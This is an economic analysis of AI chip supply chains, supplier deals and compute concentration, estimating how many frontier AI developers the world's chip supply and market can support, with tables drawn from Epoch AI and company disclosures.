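In a 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate and make sense only if Anthropic keeps growing very quickly.

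Despite these commitments, Anthropic didn't have enough long-term capacity. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. A developer that commits to too little capacity must pay high prices to catch up, but if it commits to too much, it may owe more than it can earn. Any company can struggle to forecast demand, but a mistake is more dangerous for a young one with debts this large.

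### Trading equity for supply

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators over several years, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which let it buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI receives the warrants in stages as it installs the hardware and as AMD's share price passes certain targets, the last of which is $600. At that price all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt.

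The warrants work like a discount paid for by AMD's shareholders, who give up part of the company. In return, AMD gets a famous customer whose orders help it reserve wafers and memory. OpenAI gets no cash from the warrants until it sells shares, so it must still find the money to buy and house the first gigawatt of chips.

In Nvidia's investments, by contrast, the supplier pays cash for shares in the developer. Both kinds of deal help a developer afford hardware if a supplier expects it to become very large. The OECD lists growing cross-shareholdings and partnerships among the features of AI computing that matter for competition. A supplier that owns part of one developer has at least some reason to want that developer to beat the others.

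### What a newcomer can obtain

A well-funded start-up may be able to afford a single large training run. The $17 billion cluster costs $170,000 per GPU, or about $3.90 per GPU-hour over five years, before electricity and profit. If the owner charged $6 per GPU-hour, renting 100,000 GPUs for 90 days would cost about $1.3 billion, and AI start-ups have raised sums that large. Investors put over $400 billion of venture capital into AI in the first half of 2026, and Nvidia estimates that about 70 percent of such funding is spent on compute.

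The difficulty is contract length. If the owner insisted on three years, the same GPUs would cost $15.8 billion at the same hourly price, nearly the price of the whole cluster. Lenders usually want a single tenant with a long lease before they finance a data centre, which suits large customers and leaves little capacity for a company that wants 90 days.

Nvidia has introduced a scheme that should help neoclouds rent to many customers instead of one. It promises a neocloud a minimum income on part of a new site, which reassures lenders, and takes a share of the rent above that minimum. Nvidia names start-ups and model builders among the intended users, and had committed $36 billion to agreements of this general kind by July 2026. At $60 billion per gigawatt, that sum would pay for 0.6 gigawatts, but the comparison is loose because the commitments are for renting capacity, not building it.

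A newcomer can probably obtain smaller clusters, older chips or short rentals at high prices. It can do useful research with these and may train a good model. But it would probably struggle to get a block of 100,000 current GPUs at short notice. Nvidia said in August that customers were fully using its hardware in every cloud. The newcomer's best chance is to persuade a hyperscaler or chip company to back it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. A technical reputation can therefore substitute for capital, but only for the few companies that suppliers choose to support.

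### Stacked margins

Economists have several accounts of how a powerful supplier can harm its buyers. In the oldest, which Akimitsu traces to the economist Joseph Spengler, each company in a supply chain adds its own profit margin. Spengler showed in 1950 that a chain of monopolies therefore charges more and produces less than a single company doing all the work.

Suppose customers would buy 100 − P accelerators at a price of P, and each costs 20 to make. A company that both designed and made them would earn the most, 1,600, by charging 60 and selling 40. If it were split into a foundry and a designer, the foundry would do best by charging the designer 60, and the designer would then charge 80 and sell 20. Customers would pay a third more per chip and buy half as many. The two companies would together earn only 1,200, because each would set its margin without counting the profit the other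 loses when sales fall.

Margins on AI chips compound along the supply chain. TSMC keeps 66 percent of its revenue as gross profit and Nvidia about 75 percent. If all Nvidia's suppliers had TSMC's margin, less than 9 cents of each dollar spent on Nvidia hardware would go to the suppliers' production costs. A cloud company then adds its own margin when it rents the hardware to a developer.

During a shortage, however, stacked margins determine who gets the profit but don't affect how many chips customers receive. If the industry in the example can make only 15 accelerators, it sells all 15 at a price of 85, whether one company does everything or two share the work. The situation in 2026 seems closer to this case. The harm could return later if the companies held back investment to keep prices high, or once capacity caught up with demand.

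### Refusing or delaying supply

A supplier can also sell to some buyers and shut out others, which economists call foreclosure. In the standard treatment, which Akimitsu cites, Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole (2007) explain why even a monopoly supplier with no downstream business of its own might want fewer customers.

In the example, a supplier with one buyer can earn the full monopoly profit of 1,600. With two competing buyers, each buyer fears that after it signs, the supplier will privately sell more to the other and push down the final price, so both offer less. They end up selling about 53 units between them, and total profit falls to about 1,420. The supplier can avoid this by dealing with only one buyer or by merging with it.

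A supplier that can make only 15 units has no such problem, because everyone knows it can't oversupply the market. This motive for foreclosure should therefore be weak while chips are scarce. But the shortage makes a refusal more damaging, because the rejected buyer can't get chips elsewhere. Even a six-month delay may be enough to harm a developer, since its rivals could release a better model in that time.

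The motive is stronger when a supplier competes with its customers. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic while training Gemini, and its own researchers can't use the TPUs that Anthropic is using. But Google also owns part of Anthropic and earns rent from it, so it has good reasons to keep supplying it. Nvidia calls itself a "neutral partner" to cloud companies because it owns no cloud. However, it develops its own Nemotron models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so it is closer to its customers' business than it used to be.

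Large buyers can shut out their rivals too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's purchasing leaves its competitors without enough capacity at TSMC and elsewhere. It reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose by almost $250 billion in one quarter, but Nvidia's published totals show increases of $160 billion and then $111 billion.

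The size of Nvidia's reservations isn't enough to show whether it is hoarding. If it were buying components mainly to keep them from AMD or Google, its inventory should grow much faster than its production. In July 2026 it held $31.6 billion of inventory, equal to just under four months of production costs. That looks fairly normal, because an accelerator takes three or four months to make and Nvidia was about to launch Vera Rubin. Nvidia may still have reserved more future capacity than it will need, which wouldn't show up in its inventory. Even if it only wants to secure its own supply, its rivals lose access to the capacity it reserves.

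### Price or quantity

A shortage can limit developers by making chips too expensive or by leaving too few to buy. The effect of price follows the cost-share rule already applied to packaging and HBM. In Akimitsu's notation, a 1 percent rise in the price p of an input that makes up a share θ of a product's cost C raises that cost by θ percent:

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p} = \theta.$$

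The effect is smaller if the producer can use less of the input.

Nvidia's production costs were 25 percent of its revenue in the July quarter. In 2025, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up 60 percent of component spending and packaging 16 percent, which left about 24 percent for logic wafers. If logic wafers had the same share of all Nvidia's production costs, they would make up 6 percent of the price of its hardware. That estimate is probably too high, because production costs also include assembly and other parts, and memory has become more expensive since. Nvidia's hardware is two thirds of the cost of a data centre, so the estimate puts logic wafers at about 4 percent of that cost.

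| Input | Share of Nvidia's price | Share of data-centre cost | Effect of a 50 percent price rise on data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| HBM | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| All production costs | 25% | 17% | 8% |

These estimates assume that Nvidia raises its prices by exactly as much as its costs rise. If it kept its gross margin at 75 percent, every extra dollar of cost would add four dollars to the price. The 50 percent rise in wafer prices would then add 12 percent to the price of the hardware and 8 percent to the cost of the data centre. Nvidia seems to be doing something in between. Because of what Kress called "extreme pricing conditions in memory", it expected its margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent at the end of the fiscal year, then recover slightly as its price increases took effect.

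On either assumption, a developer that could afford a $17 billion cluster could probably still afford it if wafer prices rose 50 percent. At the fab, developers are therefore limited mainly by the number of wafers available, not their price. Higher prices do move some supply to AI from other products, and *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that Wei expected PC makers to cope with the memory shortage by using less memory. Price matters more for HBM than for wafers, but the three HBM makers had little left to sell at any price.

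By the time chips reach a developer, the shortage has partly turned into a high price. TSMC avoids sudden large price increases, and its long-standing customers pay the prices they agreed. A company that needs compute next month must outbid others for whatever capacity is free, and the data centre's owner keeps the extra revenue. Anthropic's loss on short-term contracts fits this pattern. A newcomer is therefore affected greatly by the price of renting finished accelerators and hardly at all by the price of wafers.

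### Whether large customers come first

Rationing can hurt small buyers even if no supplier tries to exclude them. Nvidia's customers forecast purchases that would double its revenue in the year to January 2028, but it expected supply to allow growth of only 70 percent. If customers want 200 units and Nvidia has 170, it could give everyone 85 percent of their order. Suppose instead that hyperscalers account for half the orders and receive all of them. The other buyers would get 70 of the 100 units they wanted, so their shortfall would double from 15 to 30 percent. (Some of those forecasts are surely inflated, since customers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for too much.)

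A foundry has good reason to avoid favouritism. Having many large customers lets it play them off against each other and keep its fabs full if one of them fails, whereas it would have to accept the terms of just one or two. TSMC has bargaining power to protect, and *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports supply-chain sources as saying that it was asserting that power more openly. Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD's share of TSMC's packaging would rise in 2027 and Nvidia's would fall, which also suggests that the largest customer doesn't get everything.

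Nvidia has a similar interest in smaller buyers, because hyperscalers are designing chips to replace its own, and neoclouds and most other companies have no plans to. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprises grew 195 percent in the year to October 2026, compared with about 70 percent for hyperscalers. The smaller buyers' share of its data-centre revenue rose from about 31 to 44 percent. CoreWeave and Nebius were among the first cloud companies to receive Vera Rubin, alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

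These figures seem inconsistent with a policy of serving hyperscalers first. They are less reassuring for small AI developers, because hyperscalers and the largest labs rent capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own. Microsoft or OpenAI may end up using a GPU sold to CoreWeave. Nvidia's sales figures record only the first buyer, so they can't show how much of the growth reached new users.

In the public record, suppliers most clearly favour customers who have good credit or are strategically useful to them. Investment-grade buyers get up to a year to pay, and OpenAI got a $105 billion guarantee in exchange for using Nvidia's hardware almost exclusively at one site. Finding out whether suppliers also favour particular developers in the queue would require comparing order and delivery dates for customers offering similar terms, but TSMC and Nvidia don't publish those dates.

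## How many frontier developers the chip supply can support

Even if suppliers treated every developer alike, the world's chips could equip only so many. Let K be the world's AI compute, s the share of it that frontier developers can obtain, and k the compute that one developer needs to be competitive. The number that can compete is then at most

$$N = \frac{sK}{k}.$$

Suppose five equal developers together use 45 percent of the world's AI compute. Each uses 9 percent, so if frontier developers could obtain every chip in the world, there would be enough for about 11 of them. If they could obtain only 60 percent, there would be enough for six.

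Estimating K requires data on chip sales and on how long buyers take to install the chips. Estimating s requires knowing who holds the chips, how long their contracts run and what else they could earn with the chips. k should come from the least-equipped developer that still competes, so it depends on who counts as competing.

### The world's compute and its largest users

Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were still in warehouses or half-installed racks. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million were running, and if it takes two, 12 million were. Nobody has good data on the delay, so K is uncertain by a third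 even before counting other errors.

Epoch AI has also estimated how much of this compute five American developers use, whether owned or rented. The year-end 2025 figures below come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and most of the 2024 figures come from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired.

| Developer | End of 2024 (millions) | End of 2025 (millions) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
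|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0× |
| Total | 1.47 | 6.13 | | 4.2× |

The total is 38 percent of the 16 million H100 equivalents that were probably running. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the true total is likely to be between about 5.2 and 7.5 million, or 33 to 47 percent. With a two-quarter delay, the central estimate rises to 51 percent. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half. The 45 percent in the worked example is towards the upper end of the 33 to 47 percent range.

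The evidence behind the rows is uneven. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9. Epoch AI converted this capacity into chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips resembled Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave almost the same answer, 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so it is not a neutral source. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI started from the chips the parent companies own and made an informed guess about the share their AI labs get. DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds of the chips Google has running.

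The table also leaves out the compute that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter, but OpenAI cannot redirect those chips to research, which is a reason to leave them out.

### What a competitive developer needs

One could set k at the size of OpenAI's fleet, the average of the five fleets, or the size of SpaceXAI's much smaller one. The cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra gives a still lower figure. If its 100,000 GPUs were Nvidia GB200s, which Epoch AI rates at 2.53 H100s each, they were equivalent to about 253,000 H100s. With K at 16 million, these values of k give the following ceilings.

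| Compute one developer needs | Ceiling if developers can obtain everything | Ceiling if they can obtain half |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fleet (1.74 million) | 9 | 4 |
| Average of the five (1.23 million) | 13 | 6 |
| SpaceXAI's fleet (0.62 million) | 26 | 13 |
| One Astra-sized cluster (0.25 million) | 63 | 31 |

The last row greatly overstates how many developers the chip supply can support, because a developer needs much more than one training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went to the final runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

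A frontier developer probably does not need as many chips as OpenAI has. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving around a billion users. A developer with an equally good model and a tenth of the users could operate with far fewer chips if its investors accepted the lower revenue.

Companies slightly behind the leaders may need much less. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed research compute spending of $141 million and $216 million over twelve-month periods in 2024 and 2025, between a thirty-fifth and a twenty-third of OpenAI's in 2024. Denain and Wu suggest several reasons why followers can economise. Ideas spread through papers and rumours, a follower can train on text that a leading model has generated, and it helps simply to know that something works. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. By October 2026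 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of cybersecurity skills, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. (Z.ai had probably raised its spending by then.)

If "near" the frontier includes developers half a year behind, k could be a small fraction of what the leaders use, and the ceiling would be so high that it hardly mattered. But a follower can use less only if another developer has already done the exploration, so the low value of k can't apply to every developer at once.

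### What share developers can obtain

Most of the world's AI compute belongs to companies that have uses for it besides frontier development. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. These figures include chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so they don't show how much compute each developer uses. But they do show how few large owners a newcomer could rent from. If all five refused, it would have to find compute in the other 29 percent, part of which SpaceXAI, CoreWeave's existing customers and the Chinese companies already use.

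Some of the hyperscalers' compute would be expensive to divert from its current uses. About half of Meta's AI chips probably run the systems that choose which posts and advertisements users see, and Meta credits those systems with much of the growth in time people spend on its apps. Google has a similar advertising business and also rents chips to outside customers, often on long contracts. A frontier developer could get these chips by paying more than their current use earns, so s depends on price.

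A SpaceX deal suggests how high the price of renting chips can go. Google is renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100s, and Google is paying around $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year rentals in August 2025.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's tenth of the 16 million is 1.6 million, slightly less than OpenAI used alone. Unless they rent abroad, China's developers have to share that with every other Chinese use of AI. If a frontier developer needs as much as the average of the five American fleets, China has room for one. Epoch AI counts six leading AI firms there, so either they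 aren't frontier developers or k is well below the American average.

### How fast the ceiling falls

The ceiling falls whenever the compute that a developer needs grows faster than the world's supply. If k grows by a factor of h each year and K by a factor of g, and s stays the same, the time it takes for the ceiling to halve is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(h/g)}.$$

With h = 4 and g = 3, the ceiling halves in 2.4 years, so a ceiling of 11 would fall to between five and six in that time. Epoch AI's May article uses the same growth rates in an illustration with only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 percent within five years.

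Both rates fit the data through 2025. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, or slightly more than fourfold a year, and the five developers' combined compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025. The world's stock roughly tripled that year.

Later data point to slower growth in supply. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The growth rate of the total stock eventually follows that of sales. Suppose the stock has tripled in a year from 1 to 3, so sales were 2. If sales then grow 2.5-fold to 5, the stock reaches 8, a 2.7-fold increase, and the following year it grows 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 do show compute capacity up 2.6-fold in a year.

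Demand from the leading developers has not slowed as clearly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, tripling its spending would get OpenAI 4.5 times as much compute as the year before, but rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which probably offset much of the gain from better chips.

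The result is very sensitive to these rates.

| Yearly growth in a developer's needs | Yearly growth in world compute | Time for the ceiling to halve | Time until five developers with 45 percent use everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.3× | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 5× | 2.6× | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 years | 5.6 years |
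| 3× | 3× | Never | Never |

The 3.3-fold rate is Epoch AI's earlier estimate of supply growth since 2022. The fivefold rate is the growth in compute for frontier training runs since 2020, which is the right figure if competitors must match each other's largest models.

The slower rows are worth taking seriously because OpenAI's research compute has grown more slowly than its fleet, as a larger share of the fleet now serves users. Research accounted for about $5 billion of the $6.8 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, and about $8 billion of the $16.3 billion it spent in 2025. Applying those shares to its fleet gives about 280,000 H100 equivalents for research at the end of 2024 and 870,000 a year later, roughly a threefold increase. World supply also tripled in 2025. So if k means the compute needed to develop a frontier model, excluding the compute needed to serve it to a billion people,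 the ceiling on the number of developers may not have fallen that year. This estimate relies on rounded figures from one company over one year.

Longer training runs have also kept down the number of chips developers need. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

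### What happens when developers have absorbed the supply

In the example where the five developers' compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, the developers use all the world's compute after 2.8 years. The ceiling is then exactly five developers, and their combined compute can grow only threefold a year. In practice, supply would limit their growth earlier because other users would outbid them for some of the chips.

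Individual developers could keep growing fourfold if some of the others dropped out. If one of the five left and the other four divided its compute, each would have 25 percent more, enough to maintain the old pace for about nine months. Going from four developers to three would add another year, and from two to one would add 2.4 years. The number of developers could therefore keep falling after the headroom was gone, but more and more slowly.

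A developer can also scale back without shutting down. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 280,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. The deal did not change the world's total compute, but it gave Anthropic a larger share. SpaceXAI still had around 1.1 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026 because SpaceX was building quickly at the same time.

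The alternative is to raise world supply fourfold a year. Hyperscalers have been raising their capital spending by roughly 70 percent a year, while chips' performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year. Together these would increase new compute about 2.5-fold a year, which is close to its present growth. For fourfold growth, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, around 7 percent of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI itself sharply accelerated economic growth. Chip factories also couldn't expand that quickly, because of the constraints on cleanrooms, memory and EUV machines described earlier.

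It is unclear whether developers will run short of money before they run short of chips. Epoch AI projected in June that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends on outside investors, who have been willing so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Google's TPU systems, and Broadcom agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of it. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which is reasonable for a company growing as fast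 as Anthropic but may not hold for the tenth-largest developer.

Slower growth in compute would not stop progress. Even if annual chip purchases stayed flat, the total stock would keep growing for years, and developers could keep training new models with the chips they had. Measuring compute in H100 equivalents also leaves out some improvements. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

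### The growth of training costs

A developer must be able to pay for its share of the chips, and training costs have risen almost as fast as compute. Epoch AI found that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, and forecast that the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. It now estimates that this cost grows 3.5-fold a year. This is consistent with its estimates that compute grows fivefold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which together imply cost growth of about 3.4-fold.

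Poleg's *The price of the frontier* gets a much lower growth rate from Epoch AI's own database. The most expensive run in its chart, which goes up to July 2026, cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. The highest cost therefore doubled each year. At 3.5-fold annual growth, it would have risen about 65-fold. Part of the difference probably comes from missing data, because the leading companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025, and models without cost estimates can't count as the most expensive. The 90-day rental priced earlier for a newcomer came to $1.3 billion, so training runs have very likely reached a billion dollars on schedule.

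If the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold a year, a $1 billion run in 2026 would become a $43 billion run in 2029. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on all its compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. The trend can continue until 2029 only if revenue keeps up.

The final training run is also a small part of what a developer has to spend. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, about $8 billion of it on compute. For earlier models such as GPT-4, hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the development cost, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy the small remainder.

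### Why the market for models tends to concentrate

Few companies might end up supplying the best models, because training is a large fixed cost and serving one more user adds little to it. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), the first version of their work on this subject, the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the most capable models therefore tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company could supply the market more cheaply than several could.

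OpenAI's $19 billion of research comes to $19 for each of its billion users. Serving them took roughly another $8 billion of compute, or $8 each, for a total of $27. A rival that did the same research for 100 million users would spend $190 per user on research and $198 in all. To cover its costs, it would have to charge about seven times as much per user or do less research. Otherwise, it would need investors willing to wait for a return.

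The other part of the argument is economies of scope. One model can write code, edit text, plan a holiday and answer medical questions after some cheaper adaptation for each job. If the basic model costs 100 and each adaptation costs 5, a single company can serve four kinds of customer for 120. Four specialist companies that each trained their own model would spend 420 in total.

When Vipra and Korinek wrote in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described fierce competition. Sixteen companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4. In a popular ranking based on users' votes, the top model was expected to beat the fourth-placed one only 58 percent of the time. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which the paper cites as evidence that anyone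 willing to spend enough could enter.

The paper still expects concentration later. It argues that the number of companies a market of a given size can support is "shrinking fast" as training costs rise, but that the market is growing too, and it leaves open whether costs or the market will grow faster. Under the square-root rule used earlier for chipmakers, if the fixed cost rises 3.5-fold a year and the market doesn't grow, the number of companies it can support falls by nearly half each year. Revenue would also have to rise 3.5-fold a year to keep the number steady. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown much faster than that, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion by May 2026. But some of that growth may have come from taking customers from rivals, so it doesn't prove that the market can support more companies.

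Korinek and Vipra's assumption about running costs has proved less accurate. An AI developer needs more chips to serve more users, whereas a conventional software company can add users almost for free. An expert explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much. In the OpenAI example, doubling the number of users would cut the cost per user by 35 percent, from $27 to $17.50, compared with 50 percent if serving users were free. Large developers still have an advantage, but a smaller one than the theory implies, and it shrinks further as people use models for longer and harder tasks.

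Two other forces could help the top developer extend its lead. One is training data from users' conversations, though Korinek and Vipra consider this a minor source of improvement. They give more weight to the other, a loop in which the company with the best model uses it to build the next one. By October 2026 the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month, so this loop has at least begun. The loop also uses chips, which raises k.

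### What would change if chips were plentiful

If the world had twice as many AI chips at half the price, the ceiling set by supply would double, from 11 developers to 22 in the worked example, but the number that the market could pay for would rise much less. Hardware is 47 to 67 percent of development costs, so halving its price would cut those costs by 24 to 34 percent. Under the square-root rule, a market with room for five developers would then have room for about six. Cheaper chips would not reduce researchers' salaries or make it easier to win users away from a product they know.

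Even that gain might not last. A developer that saved money on chips could buy more of them and train a larger model, and its competitors would have to follow, as in Sutton's escalation. If every developer doubled its compute, k would double along with K and the ceiling would return to 11. Cheap chips help new developers only if better models stop requiring more chips or customers stop paying extra for the best models.

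Chip scarcity itself shuts out companies that reserved too late. It also makes it harder for them to hire, since researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, as Korinek and Vipra note. Both effects would end if there were a glut of chips.

But a chip shortage also protects weaker developers. When products are nearly identical and every company can serve the whole market, competition drives the price down to the cost of serving one more user. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to it in 2024. Companies can't recover their research costs at that price, so most eventually have to leave the market. A developer that has run out of chips can't take all its rivals' customers, however good its model is. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the world's capacity to generate AI text was growing three- to fourfold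 a year and demand about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending by the hyperscalers was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Customers who run into usage limits at the best developer have a reason to pay the second or third best. If chips became plentiful, those developers could buy more compute, but they might have fewer customers.

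## Whether chip supply or something else limits the number of developers

SpaceX has more chips than its own AI models can profitably use, and it rents many of them to Anthropic and Google, which have better models but too few chips. SpaceX's surplus did not keep it at the frontier. Anthropic stayed there despite its shortage, but it needed SpaceX's capacity badly enough to sign contracts worth up to $120.5 billion. Chips are therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the number of developers seems to depend at least as much on how many companies can earn enough from their models to pay for the chips.

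### Counting frontier developers

Counting frontier developers requires a rule for how far behind the best model a developer can be. One simple rule uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. A company counts at a given date if it has released a model that scores at least as high as the best model in the world six months earlier.

| Date | Score to match | Developers that qualify | Count |
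|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | None (judgement) | OpenAI, Google | about 2 |
| End of 2023 | GPT-4 (126) | OpenAI | 1 |
| End of 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; xAI and DeepSeek borderline | 3 to 5 |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI's o3 models (about 147) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic; xAI borderline | 3 or 4 |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (153) | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta | 4 |
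| Late 2026 | None (judgement) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; Meta borderline | 3 or 4 |

The scores up to the end of 2025 come mainly from Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, and those for May 2026 from its comparison of open and closed models. Epoch AI revises its scores, so they are comparable only within a row. Most are also uncertain by at least two or three points, which is why several companies are borderline. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, so the 2023 row is more reliable than it appears.

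Anthropic and Google joined OpenAI in the leading group during 2024 and have stayed there. The other developers have moved in and out of it. xAI, now part of SpaceX, reached the group soon after its founding in 2023, and its Grok 4 model barely qualified at the end of 2025, scoring 147.4. According to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, by August 2026 Elon Musk was telling staff at Cursor, a coding start-up that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind. Partly for that reason, the count excludes SpaceX from May 2026. Meta had no qualifying model at the end of 2025 but returned in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which scored 155.

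A looser rule that counts developers up to nine months behind would add Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek to the list at the end of 2025, for a total of seven. In May 2026 the total would be six, with China's Z.ai falling short by less than a tenth of a point. Under either rule the number is well below a dozen and has not fallen steadily since 2024.

Counting every company that has used a fixed amount of compute gives a very different result. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, from 12 developers including Huawei, the start-up Inflection and the oil company Aramco. The list did not include DeepSeek, although its R1 model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was included. A fixed threshold also gets easier to pass as chips improve, so such a count would keep rising even if only two companies were left at the frontier. The first known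 model above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. Based on past trends, Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

### Comparing the count with chip concentration

The same few firms dominated each step of chipmaking throughout these years, while the number of frontier developers rose from one to three or more in 2024. Since chip concentration stayed the same, it can't explain that increase, and the comparison doesn't support the idea that concentration drives the number of developers from year to year.

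Memory is the only step where market shares shifted. Its concentration index fell from nearly 4,800 to about 3,900 in the year to mid-2026, while the number of developers hardly changed. One year is far too short to conclude much, since a memory maker's gain in market share takes time to affect who can train a model.

Shortages make a somewhat better test because they did vary. The number of developers multiplied in 2024, even though AI chips were using nearly all the world's packaging capacity, so a shortage evidently doesn't prevent entry by itself. But entry was cheaper then because the largest training runs needed far fewer chips than they do now.

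The comparison rules out a strong version of the argument, that three leading-edge chipmakers leave room for only one or two developers. It can't show how many developers there would have been with ten chipmakers instead of three, because a company that never obtained the chips to train a model has no score and isn't counted.

### Akimitsu's contrary evidence

Akimitsu argues that the market for models is one of the least concentrated parts of the AI industry, citing two concentration indices. The first is based on usage at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026 its largest provider had 19 percent of usage and no other had as much as 16 percent. The index was 1,149, equivalent to about nine companies of equal size. The second is based on how many "frontier models" each developer released in 2025. It was about 490, equivalent to about 20 equal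 developers. Both are far below the US threshold of 1,800.

OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, and its figures leave out direct use of ChatGPT and Claude. Chinese models had about 66 percent of its usage in July, but China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Akimitsu acknowledges that the platform is a proxy and that its figures change from month to month.

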